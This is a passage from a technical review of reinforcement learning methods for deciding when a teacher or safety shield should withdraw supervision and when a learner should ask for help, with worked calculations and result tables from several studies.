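Yu and colleagues justify the first condition with a *first-order* argument, which considers only the immediate effect of a very small training step. Let g be the change to the student that increases reward fastest, and h the change that increases the discrepancy fastest. Training with a teacher moves the student in the direction g − λh, where λ is the imitation weight. For a small step of size η, the effects are

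gain in reward with the teacher ≈ η × (‖g‖² − λ g·h)

gain in reward without the teacher ≈ η × ‖g‖²

change in discrepancy with the teacher ≈ η × (g·h − λ‖h‖²)

The product g·h is positive when changes that increase reward also move the student away from the teacher. The teacher then slows learning, and removing it adds ηλ g·h to the immediate gain. When g·h is negative, the teacher speeds up learning.

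The engineer can't easily observe g·h but can observe the discrepancy. If the discrepancy has stopped shrinking, the third formula gives g·h ≥ λ‖h‖². The right-hand side can't be negative, so the two goals conflict, unless h is close to zero and the teacher has almost no effect. Suppose ‖g‖² = 4, ‖h‖² = 1, g·h = 1 and λ = 0.5. The discrepancy then rises at a rate of 0.5, and reward grows at a rate of 3.5 instead of the 4 it would have without the teacher.

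The signal can come late. If g·h were 0.3 in the same example, the teacher would already be slowing the student down, but the discrepancy would still be shrinking. The argument also doesn't account for sampling noise or for the possibility that imitation now makes later learning easier. It supports treating a stalled discrepancy as a warning sign, but doesn't prove that the teacher should be withdrawn at that moment.

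Yu and colleagues give an example of the conflict. A student had to heat a tomato and correctly set off for the microwave, but the teacher gave this action a very low probability, so imitating the teacher would have discouraged a step that led to success. In another test, they removed the reward but kept the teacher at the trigger point, and the student's performance fell.

### Exact timing or any exit

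Yu and colleagues removed parts of the rule to see which mattered. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter student on household tasks, with 150 steps of training.

| Exit rule | Teacher leaves at step | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 60 | 93.8% |
| Success condition only | 50 | 89.0% |
| Discrepancy condition only | 100 | 89.0% |
| Teacher never leaves | – | 82.8% |
| No teacher at all | 0 | 75.0% |

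They also tried other thresholds while keeping both conditions.

| Required rebound | Required share of teacher's success | Teacher leaves at step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 55 | 90.6% |
| 0 | 90% | 60 | 93.8% |
| 0.03 | 90% | 65 | 89.1% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 75 | 91.4% |
| 0 | 100% | 95 | 91.4% |

The default rule did best in both tables, but the validation set for these tasks had only 128 episodes. The difference between 93.8% and 89.0% is about six episodes, and the 95% margin of error for such a difference is about 7 percentage points. Performance also didn't vary with timing in a clear pattern. Withdrawing supervision five steps later than the default lowered performance by 4.7 points, but withdrawing it 35 steps later lowered it by only 2.4. Yu and colleagues describe final performance as relatively stable across thresholds.

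The default rule needs both conditions at once, so within a single training run it can't fire before the rule that uses only the discrepancy condition. In the first table, however, the discrepancy-only rule fired 40 steps later than the default. The two runs must have developed differently, which makes it even harder to attribute a few points of success to the rule.

The evidence for withdrawing the teacher at some point is stronger. All seven exit rules in the two tables beat keeping the teacher, by 6 to 11 points, although all seven were compared with the same single run. The default rule beat a permanent teacher for all three student sizes on both sets of tasks, by 4.8 points on average. For the 3-billion-parameter student on household tasks, withdrawing the teacher at any point between steps 50 and 100 seems to have provided most of the benefit.

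Yu and colleagues also compared their rule with a linear schedule, which fluctuated more and ended lower. They tested only one linear schedule, though, and the GATS experiments show how much a linear schedule's result can depend on its horizon. The discrepancy stopped shrinking anywhere from step 50 to step 90, depending on the model and task, so no single fixed step would have matched every case. But if withdrawing supervision anywhere within a wide range of steps works nearly as well, a fixed step near the middle might work too.

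### SRATRL: counting interventions

When a teacher can override the student, a low rate of interventions can be used as a sign of the student's competence. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the intervention rate this way in SRATRL, a method that trains a simulated car to change lanes on a highway. The teacher learned to drive in a simpler simulation, without the rewards of the final task.

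The override depends on a safety cost, which measures how close the car is to its neighbors:

cost = max(0, 1 − distance / (1.2 seconds × speed))

At 20 meters per second, the car needs a gap of 24 meters for a cost of zero. A gap of 12 meters costs 0.5. The student drives until the cost exceeds a threshold τ, and the teacher then drives until the end of the episode. After each *epoch*, a block of 4,000 steps, the method updates the threshold:

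new τ = τ + 0.5 × (reference rate − intervention rate)

The intervention rate is the share of recent steps on which the teacher drove. If it is below the reference rate, τ rises and the student may take more risks before the teacher steps in. Huang, Li and colleagues tried four reference rates from 0.1% to 10%, and 5% gave the highest reward.

SRATRL also penalizes actions that the teacher would be unlikely to take, and the penalty is larger when the student is breaking its safety limit. It gives less weight to the teacher's driving where the student would be unlikely to choose the same action. The table shows results in medium traffic.

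| Driver | Reward | Safety cost | Crashes | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 16.3 | 1.96 | 75% | 20.3 |
| Teacher | 30.4 | 0.25 | 1% | 18.8 |
| Student trained with safety limits but no teacher | 42.5 | 0.68 | 5% | 20.3 |
| Student trained with an earlier takeover method | 44.6 | 0.60 | 3% | 20.7 |
| SRATRL with a fixed intervention setting | 47.0 | 0.28 | 6% | 19.3 |
| SRATRL | 47.3 | 0.11 | 1% | 21.8 |

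The student drove faster than its teacher and crashed no more often. Replacing the moving threshold with a fixed setting barely changed the reward but raised the crash rate from 1% to 6%. This is some evidence for adapting the threshold, but the only alternative tested was this fixed setting, not a schedule that loosened over time. With recorded highway traffic, SRATRL's crash rate was 9%, against 11% for the earlier takeover method and 15% for the student with no teacher.

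### When the threshold changes the measurement

The intervention rate depends on both the threshold and the student's driving. A higher threshold allows riskier driving before the teacher steps in, so interventions become rarer even if the student drives as before. The lower rate can then lead SRATRL to raise the threshold again.

A short calculation, which does not come from Huang, Li and colleagues, shows how far this can go. Suppose a student never learns anything. At a threshold of 0.6, the teacher drives on 4% of steps. For every 0.1 that the threshold rises, this share falls by one percentage point, and it reaches zero at a threshold of 1. The reference rate is 5%, and each update uses only the latest epoch. The first update is

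new τ = 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.04) = 0.605

At 0.605, the teacher drives on 3.95% of steps, so the next increase is slightly larger.

| Epoch | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Share of steps with the teacher driving | 4.0% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0% |

After 33 epochs, the teacher no longer drives and the student appears perfectly safe. Training in the actual experiments lasted about 125 epochs, which would have left plenty of time for this to happen. With a small difference at the start, the same feedback can instead make the student more dependent on the teacher. If the threshold starts at 0.4, the teacher initially drives on 6% of steps, which is above the reference rate. The threshold then falls to zero over 33 epochs, and the teacher's share rises to 10%.

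Huang, Li and colleagues plot the intervention rate during training, and it falls as they intended. A rising threshold could produce the same curve without any learning, so this plot alone isn't evidence of competence. Their other measurements show that the student did improve in this experiment. Safety cost and crashes also fell during training even though the teacher was driving less, which would not happen if the threshold had merely become more permissive. The trained student also had a 1% crash rate in a separate test.

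On another task, an engineer who watched only the intervention rate could not tell these two explanations apart. The engineer could also record how often the student exceeds the original threshold, even after the threshold for taking over has risen. In the calculation above, that count would stay the same, showing that the student had learned nothing.

### Weakening a shield when progress stalls

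The triggers so far withdraw the teacher when the student does well. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, do the opposite and reduce supervision when the student stops making progress. Their teacher is a shield that calculates the lowest achievable probability of disaster after each action, typically over the next ten steps. It then allows an action only if

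δ × risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest action

A strictness δ of 1 allows only the safest actions, and a δ of 0 allows everything. If the safest action carries a 2% risk, δ = 0.5 allows actions with a risk of up to 4%, and δ = 0.25 allows up to 8%.

With *iterative weakening*, the shield lowers δ slightly when the student's progress stalls and restores the old value as soon as progress resumes. In Pac-Man, for example, a strict shield might keep the student in a safe corner while the remaining dots are near a ghost. A weaker shield lets the student leave the corner, and the strict shield returns once the student is collecting dots again.

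This rule and SRATRL respond to poor performance in opposite ways because they assume different causes. Jansen and colleagues assume that the shield is holding the student back, so they loosen it. In SRATRL, frequent interventions suggest that the student is unsafe, so the teacher steps in sooner. Either assumption can be wrong. If a student stalls because it hasn't learned the task, a weaker shield exposes it to more danger without fixing the problem. The reward curve can look equally flat whether the shield is holding the student back or the student hasn't learned the task, so a trigger needs another measurement to tell which is happening. RetireOPD's discrepancy is meant to serve this purpose for imitation.

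Jansen and colleagues tested iteratively weakened shields during 300 training episodes of Pac-Man. On the smallest map, with one ghost, the student won 84% of games with a shield and 4% without. On the largest, with four ghosts, it won no games either way, but its average score was 340 with a shield and −129 without. They did not compare these results with a shield of constant strictness, so the results show that having a shield helped, but not whether weakening it did.

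## Learned policies for asking for help

With an uncertainty trigger, an engineer sets the threshold by hand, and under the value-of-advice rule, the student must estimate the value of each answer. An alternative is to make asking one of the student's actions and subtract a penalty from its reward for each request. The student then learns when to ask the same way it learns to steer, by asking in different states and finding out whether the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

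### The price of a request

With a price of c per request, the student maximizes

expected total reward − c × expected number of requests

With a hard budget of B requests, it maximizes

expected total reward, as long as the expected number of requests is at most B

Suppose a robot has to cross open floor and then pass the stairs to reach a door, which earns a reward of 1. Alone, it gets across the floor 90% of the time and past the stairs 60% of the time. Each request for help guarantees success on one of the two parts and subtracts c from the total reward. If the robot asks only at the stairs, it makes the request only in the 90% of attempts that get that far, so its expected total is 0.9 × (1 − c). The table compares the four possible policies at three values of c, without discounting.

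| Policy | c = 0.05 | c = 0.20 | c = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.54 | 0.54 | **0.54** |
| Ask on the floor only | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ask at the stairs only | 0.86 | **0.72** | 0.45 |
| Ask in both places | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The best policy changes when the penalty for asking reaches about 0.09 and again at about 0.40. Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on what the robot will do later. At a penalty of 0.07, asking on the floor is worthwhile only if the robot will also ask at the stairs, because otherwise it often falls there and wastes the help. Reinforcement learning can account for this because an action's value includes later rewards and penalties, whereas an uncertainty threshold depends only on the current state.

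A constant penalty for asking for help can work as a competence trigger. If the robot learns to pass the stairs alone 95% of the time, help there adds only 0.05 to its expected reward, so with a penalty of 0.20 it stops asking. This works only if the learner improves. *PACT* (2026), which compares ways for robots to ask questions of the people they assist, describes a similar pattern in which two trained asking policies often started with many questions and later asked at a steady or lower rate.

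The fee for asking also affects how long a student should try alone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives the best policy for an agent that can search for a solution or ask a person. In one example, the agent should ask at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, three if it is 8, and six if it is 60.

### The best rule under a budget

For a simpler problem, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, prove which requests a budget should cover. A program classifies cases one at a time, such as patients in an emergency room, and can ask an expert for more information first. The expected gain is the program's expected error alone minus its expected error with the expert's information. If the budget covers a share β of cases, the best rule is

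ask if expected gain > τ

where τ is the smallest non-negative number that the gain exceeds in at most a share β of cases. With a budget of 20%, the program asks in the 20% of cases where help is worth most. If help has a positive gain in only 12% of cases, it asks in those and leaves the rest of the budget unspent. The threshold τ acts as a price, since a program that paid τ per request would ask in the same cases.

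The proof assumes that both the program that works alone and the one that uses the expert's information have finished training. It also requires the true expected gains, which the program has to estimate in practice, and assumes that these vary continuously, so that no large group of cases shares exactly the same gain. Suppose half of a robot's tasks start beside the stairs, where help adds 0.4, and the rest start on open floor, where it adds 0.1. If the robot can get help on 25% of its tasks, no threshold will select exactly that share, because any threshold selects either all the tasks beside the stairs or none of them. The robot would have to choose among them at random.

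A reinforcement learner also violates the first assumption, because the gain from help changes as it learns. The learner's requests affect which states it visits next and may make later requests unnecessary. The theorem therefore describes how to ration help for a learner that has finished training, but not how to withdraw help during training.

### Learning from the price

In *Ask4Help*, Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022) added a learned policy for requesting help to a simulated household robot. They froze the robot's existing network and trained a small second network that used its internal state to decide, at each step, whether the robot or the teacher should act. In an object-finding task, the second network lost 10 points for a failed attempt, 1 point for the first request in an attempt and 0.01 points for each step the teacher took.

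Under these penalties, 20 steps of help incur a penalty of 1.2 points, so without discounting they are worthwhile if they raise the chance of success by more than 12 percentage points. If the penalty for failure were 30 points, an increase of more than 4 percentage points would be enough. If it were 1 point, that much help would never be worthwhile. Singh and colleagues trained one policy on 30 failure penalties from 1 to 30 and gave it the current penalty as an input, so the user can change how often the robot asks for help without retraining it.

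The robot's success rate rose from 52% to 86% when the teacher acted on about 13% of steps. The table shows results for a harder task, in which the robot had to put the objects in a room back in their places. The hand-set rule asks for help when the robot's two most likely actions have similar probabilities.

| Rule for asking | Steps taken by the teacher | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 6.9% |
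| Random | 40% | 77.5% |
| Random | 70% | 89.6% |
| Hand-set rule | 48% | 81.4% |
| Hand-set rule | 63% | 89.9% |
| Ask4Help | 39% | 90.4% |

With almost the same amount of help, the robot succeeded 13 percentage points more often using the learned policy than when it asked at random. Timing had a much larger effect here than in the BabyAI experiment, but the results aren't directly comparable because the BabyAI student was learning its task, while the household robot learned nothing from the help. Singh and colleagues note that the robot may ask repeatedly from the same state. The asking policy improves how the robot and teacher work together, but it doesn't make the robot ready for a handover.

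The learned asking policy depends on the robot's competence. When Singh and colleagues replaced the trained robot with one that moved at random and trained a new asking policy for it, the teacher took 99% of the steps, up from 12% with the trained robot.

*Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called When2Ask, which uses a different kind of penalty for asking. A language model plans for a student in a grid world, giving instructions such as "pick up the yellow key". At each step, the student either continues with the current plan or asks for a new one. It receives a penalty only if the new plan is the same as the old one, so it learns to ask when it has seen something that should change the plan. The table shows two of the five tasks, both of which involve opening a locked door.

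| Rule for asking | Requests, one key | Success, one key | Requests, several keys | Success, several keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the current instruction ends | 1.6 | 59% | 2.0 | 43% |
| Every step | 25.8 | 100% | 62.0 | 49% |
| Half of steps, at random | 12.8 | 100% | 23.8 | 81% |
| When2Ask | 4.2 | 100% | 3.3 | 83% |

Asking at every step did badly when there were several keys because the text description of the room left out the student's position relative to objects. The language model therefore sometimes repeated an old instruction, and the student undid its own progress. When2Ask learned not to ask in those situations. It had to learn this from the task reward, because the penalty for requests that left the plan unchanged did not apply to requests that produced a new but worse plan.

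### Training without the teacher

A student that learns from prices has to make many requests in training, including useless ones. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this with a method called HULA, which needs no teacher until after training. Alongside the usual Q-function, the student learns the expected square of its return, and then calculates

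variance of return = expected squared return − (expected return)²

After training, it asks wherever the variance reaches a threshold. The engineer can lower the threshold to allow more requests.

Singi and colleagues compared HULA with students that were penalized for each request, in grid worlds where the student's moves went in the intended direction only 45% of the time and otherwise in a random one. The teacher's moves always went in the intended direction. Each penalized student made about 70,000 requests during training. In a world with traps, HULA did about as well as the penalized students for the same number of requests after training. In a second world, the penalized student took a short route between traps because it had learned that it could ask for help there, and it got more reward than HULA, which went around. HULA did better in a third world, where the student could see only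 nearby squares and had a budget of more than two and up to eight requests.

Return variance includes aleatoric uncertainty, which is usually a poor reason to ask for help. It was a good reason in the slippery worlds because the teacher could remove the randomness. However, requests prompted by this uncertainty would not become less frequent as the learner gained experience.

Variance can also miss a student that consistently fails. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a student that succeeds with probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p). That is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, but 0.09 at both 90% and 10%. With a threshold of 0.2, a student that fails nine times in ten would get no help. Singi and colleagues' argument that there are fewer ways to help when the outcome is certain does not hold when that outcome is failure.

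### Interrupting a person

When the teacher is a person with other work to do, the burden of a request for help is hard to quantify. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained an alert policy for a robot that explores unfamiliar terrain. They used records of 134 simulated missions, so training did not require interrupting anyone. The policy's network also predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after help.

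The reward for a useful alert is larger than the penalty for a useless one. The agent earns 1 point for exploring new ground and between 6 and 11 points for an alert that leads to help and progress. It loses 1 point for an alert that brings help but no progress.

Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while also checking its object detections. Each completed three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule, and one with alerts from the learned policy. The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

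| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

All the differences in this table between the learned policy and the fixed rule were statistically significant. However, people did not trust the robot significantly more with the learned policy, or rate its alerts as more useful.

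Jiang and colleagues also checked whether help caused the progress that followed it. They replayed 40 simulated situations with and without intervention, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). In simulation, the robot explored about 6% more under the learned policy than under a hand-set rule that used the same two predictions, with either expert or novice helpers, so the predictions don't account for the whole improvement.

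### When control should pass

*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates deciding whether an attempt needs help from deciding when the teacher should take over. The robots learn by imitation, without reward. The teacher takes over partway through an attempt and finishes it, and the robot then trains on the teacher's actions.

One experiment tested timing alone by training copies of the same robot on a drawer task that required grasping an object in an unfamiliar position. The teacher took over at one of six fixed steps, and every copy trained on the same number of teacher actions. Success was 42% when the teacher took over immediately and 78% when it waited until step 80. The robot could already do the earlier part of the task, so an immediate takeover used many of the teacher's actions to demonstrate what the robot already knew. A takeover that comes too late can miss part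 of the skill the robot needs to learn.

Timing probably mattered more here than in the BabyAI experiment because the robot lacked one specific skill, which it needed at a predictable point in the task.

TimelyDAgger chooses the takeover point by monitoring how far the robot's internal signals differ from those recorded during successful demonstrations. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the teacher takes over. The teacher's first few actions then adjust the threshold for later attempts:

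1. If the teacher starts by reversing the robot's last movement, help came too late, and the threshold falls.
2. If there was no reversal and the robot would have done the same as the teacher, help came too early, and the threshold rises.
3. Otherwise the threshold stays the same.

With TimelyDAgger, the robot learns from the results of its requests for help, without a penalty for asking. In simulations that gave each method the same number of teacher actions, TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of task and robot model. The teacher was a program that the researchers assumed could finish the task from any point where it took over, which a person may not be able to do.

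### EAPO: a learned request and a clock

Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *EAPO*, combine a learned request with a fixed schedule. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. While working on a problem, the model could consult up to three copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. It learned when to consult them and what to ask, but at training step s it received each answer only with probability

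1 / s

The model therefore received every answer at step 1, one in ten at step 10 and one in a hundred at step 100. If it asked equally often throughout a run of 300 steps, about half of the answers it received would come in the first 13 steps. The number of turns allowed per problem also fell during training.

The table compares this schedule with three others. Scores are averages over three sets of competition problems, which the model solved without help.

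| Probability of receiving an answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| No teachers | 59.2 |
| 0.02 throughout | 59.7 |
| 1/√s | 62.8 |
| 1/s | 64.1 |
| 1/s² | 59.8 |

Song and colleagues chose the constant rate of 0.02 to match the total help under the 1/s schedule. Help concentrated early in training added 4.9 points, while the same amount spread evenly added only 0.5. This supports giving help early and then withdrawing it, as in early advising. The comparison has no margins of error, though, and it matches the chance of receiving an answer, not the number of answers each model used.

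The model also asked less often as training continued. Song and colleagues attribute this partly to the model absorbing what the teachers taught it. But a model that had learned nothing would also have a reason to stop asking, because requests use up turns and by step 100 are almost never answered. The falling request rate alone, like SRATRL's intervention rate, is therefore weak evidence of competence. Song and colleagues also mention a penalty for consulting, but their reward formula includes only the quality of the answer and a small reward for correct formatting, so the training schedule, rather than a penalty, ensures that the help ends.

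### Asking too much

If asking carries no penalty and the teacher is always right, the best policy is to ask at every step. Singi and colleagues give this as the reason for penalizing their students' requests for help. A student that asks at every step may score well but never practices alone.

Telling a trained model the penalty for requesting help may not stop it from asking too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes tests of seven language models that could answer a question alone or wait for an expert. Gemma-4-E4B-it asked for help on 62% of trials when the penalty for waiting was 0.1 points. It still asked on 56% when the penalty was 1.5 points, which meant that every request lowered its score. On the questions where it was most confident, Qwen3-32B asked on 83.9% of trials at the smaller penalty, while a model that maximized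 its expected score would have asked on fewer than 5%. The models were told the penalty in the prompt but were not trained on it, so these results show a tendency that training would have to overcome.

### Ceasing to ask

A large penalty for asking for help can stop requests altogether, as it did in the BabyAI experiment. A student that no longer asks gets no new evidence about how useful help is, so it may not start asking again even when a better teacher arrives or the task gets harder.

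Singi and colleagues had a related problem on the short route between traps. None of the many request penalties they tried produced a student that could finish the task with two requests. They suggest that a high penalty distorts the reward and makes the task harder to learn. Another possible reason is that request rates can jump as the penalty changes. In the example with the floor and the stairs, the robot makes two requests per attempt at a penalty just below 0.09 and an average of 0.9 just above it, so no penalty reliably gives an average of 1.5. An engineer with a strict limit on requests may therefore need to enforce it directly.

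The reward can also encourage good questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes a reward for each request, with a condition that prevents the model from doing well by never asking. Models trained this way asked better questions on new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved their questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

### Learning one helper's habits

A student trained with one teacher learns when that particular teacher is useful. In When2Ask, the student learned not to ask in some situations because of a flaw in how the language model received information. If an engineer fixed the flaw, the student would still avoid asking in those situations, even where the answers had become useful, until it was retrained.

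Singh and colleagues trained Ask4Help with a program that knew the shortest path, then tested how well it worked with unfamiliar helpers. On 131 attempts, the success rate was 87.7% with that program, 81.6% with 11 human helpers and 55.7% with no help. Some of the gap between the program and the people came from people ending an attempt when they could see the object but the robot was still too far away.

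When the teacher program chose 80% of its actions at random, success on the full set of test rooms fell from 86% to 67%, still above the 52% without help. But the robot asked for help more often, and the teacher's share of steps rose from 11% to 21%, probably because bad advice left the robot stuck and it had learned to ask when stuck. A policy that tracked the value of each answer might have asked less.

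Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests for this problem in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. The student trains without any expert, then has to decide when to hand control to unfamiliar experts in environments that differ from those it trained in.

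## How well competence estimates track competence

An engineer can check a competence estimate by recording it before a series of attempts, letting the student make those attempts alone, and comparing the estimate with the results.

### Three tests of an estimate

To calculate *calibration error*, researchers usually sort attempts into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and success rate:

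calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of attempts × |average confidence − success rate|)

A student can bring this to zero by reporting its overall success rate before every attempt, like the robot that reported 60% on both sides of the room.

*Ranking* is the ability to give successes higher estimates than failures. Researchers usually report it as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the estimates counts, so a student that halved all its estimates would keep the same AUROC.

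*Accuracy at the threshold* compares the success rate the engineer expected with the actual rate on only those attempts for which the rule would withdraw the teacher.

A competence estimate can have low calibration error and rank cases well but still be inaccurate at the threshold for withdrawing supervision. Suppose an engineer plans to withdraw the teacher wherever a robot's reported confidence is at least 95%, and first tests the robot on 1,000 solo crossings.

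| Reported confidence | Crossings | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| 80% | 560 | 448 | 80% |
| 98% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The calibration error is 0.04 × 0.38, or about 0.015, and the AUROC is 0.82. Both are good results. But the teacher would leave only in the 40 cases on the last row. The engineer expected the robot to fail in about one of them, and it fails in 16. Cases like these are too rare to affect an average over all crossings much. The margin of error that Shihab and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

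A badly calibrated competence estimate can still be useful for deciding when to withdraw supervision. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time whenever it estimates its success rate at 70%, an engineer who knows this and wants 90% success can set the threshold at 70%.

### Uncertainty over the course of training

An uncertainty measure is not a probability of success, so calibration error does not apply to it directly. A measure used to decide on a handover should at least be higher when the student is bad at the task than when the student is good at it.

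Tai and colleagues tracked CCGE's explicit uncertainty measure in students that used a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method in which a neural network learns the Q-function. The measure predicts the network's future errors, but here it did not influence training. They combined 150 runs with varied settings on four tasks. On CartPole, uncertainty began low before the rise and fall already described. They attribute the low start to the beginner dropping the pole at once and seeing few kinds of situation, which leaves little for it to predict wrongly.

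Suppose the student's uncertainty starts at 0.1, peaks at 0.6 and ends at 0.2. A trigger that withdraws the teacher when uncertainty is below 0.3 would withdraw it at the first step, when the student knows nothing. No other threshold works, because any threshold high enough to withdraw the teacher from the trained student would also withdraw it from the beginner. The engineer could forbid withdrawal early in training, but would then have to choose for how long, which is the same problem as choosing a horizon.

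The pattern was weaker on Acrobot, where the student swings up a two-part arm, and on Mountain Car. On LunarLander, the hardest of the four tasks, average uncertainty rose and then levelled off, so a student that had learned to land would look less ready than an untrained one.

Individual runs were also hard to interpret, because an engineer could not tell from the uncertainty curve alone whether the student was improving or getting worse. On Mountain Car, uncertainty jumped when the student first reached the top of the hill, which is a sign of progress. In one CartPole run, uncertainty also changed as performance collapsed.

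### Four uncertainty methods compared

Some of this could be due to the measure used. Charpentier and colleagues compared four methods by adding each to a DQN student on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, with five runs per method. They also fed trained students random noise in place of the state to test whether the methods could recognize an unfamiliar environment.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Fell during training | Recognized noise |
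|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Variation when parts of the network are off | No | Poorly |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between separate networks | No | Poorly |
| Deep kernel learning | Distance from states seen in training | No | Well |
| Evidential network | How much training data lies near the state | Yes | Well |

Dropout and ensembles, which are closely related to the measures used in most of the advice experiments, failed both tests. Nothing in an ensemble's design ensures that its networks will disagree about an input unlike the training data. The other two methods compare the input with the training data, and in theory their uncertainty must increase when the input is far from that data.

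Charpentier and colleagues then added increasingly strong noise to the states, actions or physics of the tasks. Stronger noise in states and actions lowered every student's reward, so a useful uncertainty estimate should have risen with the noise. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network consistently gave higher uncertainty when the states were noisy. Noisy actions were the hardest case, and none of the four methods comes with a guarantee for them. A robot whose wheels have started to slip may therefore see familiar squares and report low uncertainty while its competence falls.

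Later work is more favorable to ensembles. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) describes them as a reliable practical standard and introduces a single network that performs comparably to a large ensemble with much less computation. But a network that matches an ensemble may also share its faults. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports practical difficulties in representing value uncertainty and in passing it from one state to the next. Networks that started from a prior over possible functions gave better-calibrated uncertainty. That paper uses uncertainty for exploration, to identify the action most worth trying. A handover also requires a level at which uncertainty is low enough, and low uncertainty must go with good performance, but the evidential network meets neither requirement by itself.

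### Scores earned under supervision

A success rate measures competence more directly than uncertainty does, provided the student earned it without supervision. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how misleading a score earned under supervision can be. Their students played a two-player version of the game Snake, in which a player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. At each crossing, a shield calculated each corridor's risk of a collision in the next few steps and blocked those above a threshold, which was 1% for a strict shield and 50% for a lenient one.

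In some versions, the student also received a reward of −100 each time the shield blocked an action, so that it could learn which actions were unsafe. After 270,000 training steps, every student played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one. The table shows the results for students whose rewards encouraged risk-taking.

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
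|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

The four students performed almost equally when tested with the shield on, and the one trained without a shield came third. That same student had 94 more wins than the next best when the shield was off. An engineer looking only at supervised scores would have had no warning of this, and the shielded students had also earned more reward throughout training.

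When playing without a shield, the student that had trained with a strict shield and no penalties won 172 fewer games than the student that had trained without a shield. Adding penalties recovered 78 of those wins, just under half. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties did not work better because they were given for moves that might lead to a crash some steps later, not for the crash itself, which could make the danger harder to learn. With a more cautious set of rewards, penalties from a strict shield again reduced crashes, but the student that trained without a shield still crashed least.

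These results seem to conflict with those of Carr and colleagues, whose students had fewer violations after losing a shield than students that never had one. The difference is probably due to practice, since Carr's students kept learning for 4,000 episodes after the shield began to be withdrawn, whereas Könighofer's had to play without it immediately.

An engineer has to test the learner's competence with the teacher absent. Könighofer and colleagues did this by interrupting training every 10,000 steps to run 1,000 games with the shield off. SRATRL's intervention rate cannot replace such a test, but GATS does not need one because its student already acts alone.

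If it would be dangerous for the student to fail without the teacher, the engineer can test it in a simulator, or keep the teacher on standby and count every takeover as a failure. If the teacher always steps in before an accident, the second method gives a cautious estimate of competence, because the student might sometimes have recovered by itself.

### Lucky results in repeated checks

Even a fair solo test is subject to luck. Suppose a teacher succeeds on 74% of tasks and leaves for good once the student reaches that rate in a test of 128 episodes. The student's true success rate is stuck at 65%. The standard deviation of the measured rate is

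√(0.65 × 0.35 / 128) ≈ 0.042

so the student needs a result about two standard deviations above its average. The probability of the required 95 successes or more is about 1.65%.

But an engineer who tests the student throughout training gives it many chances. Over 30 independent checks, the probability of at least one lucky pass is

1 − (1 − 0.0165)³⁰ ≈ 0.39

The trigger would therefore release this student too early in about two out of five training runs. On the test that releases it, the student scores about 75% on average, ten points above its true rate. The test is unbiased, but this student passes only when its score is high by chance.

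Requiring two passes in a row almost removes the problem. The probability of passing two given consecutive checks is about 0.0165², or 0.027%, and a run of 30 checks contains 29 consecutive pairs. The table compares this rule with a longer test, each using 3,840 test episodes.

| Rule | Checks | Episodes per check | Probability of early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 30 | 128 | 39% |
| One pass | 15 | 256 | 1.5% |
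| Two passes in a row | 30 | 128 | 0.8% |

This delays the withdrawal of supervision. A student whose true rate is 80% passes about 96% of its checks, so it waits for about two checks on average instead of one. A student exactly at 74% passes about half of its checks, and its average wait rises from about two checks to between five and six. The delay does little harm if the teacher has just become redundant, but it does more if the teacher has started to hold the student back.

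The calculation assumes that each check uses new episodes. The moving average in GATS breaks this assumption. Successive averages share four of their five batches, so a second pass adds little evidence. Testing on the same 128 tasks every time causes a similar problem, because a set that happens to be easy for the student will be easy at every check.

### Language models that predict their own success

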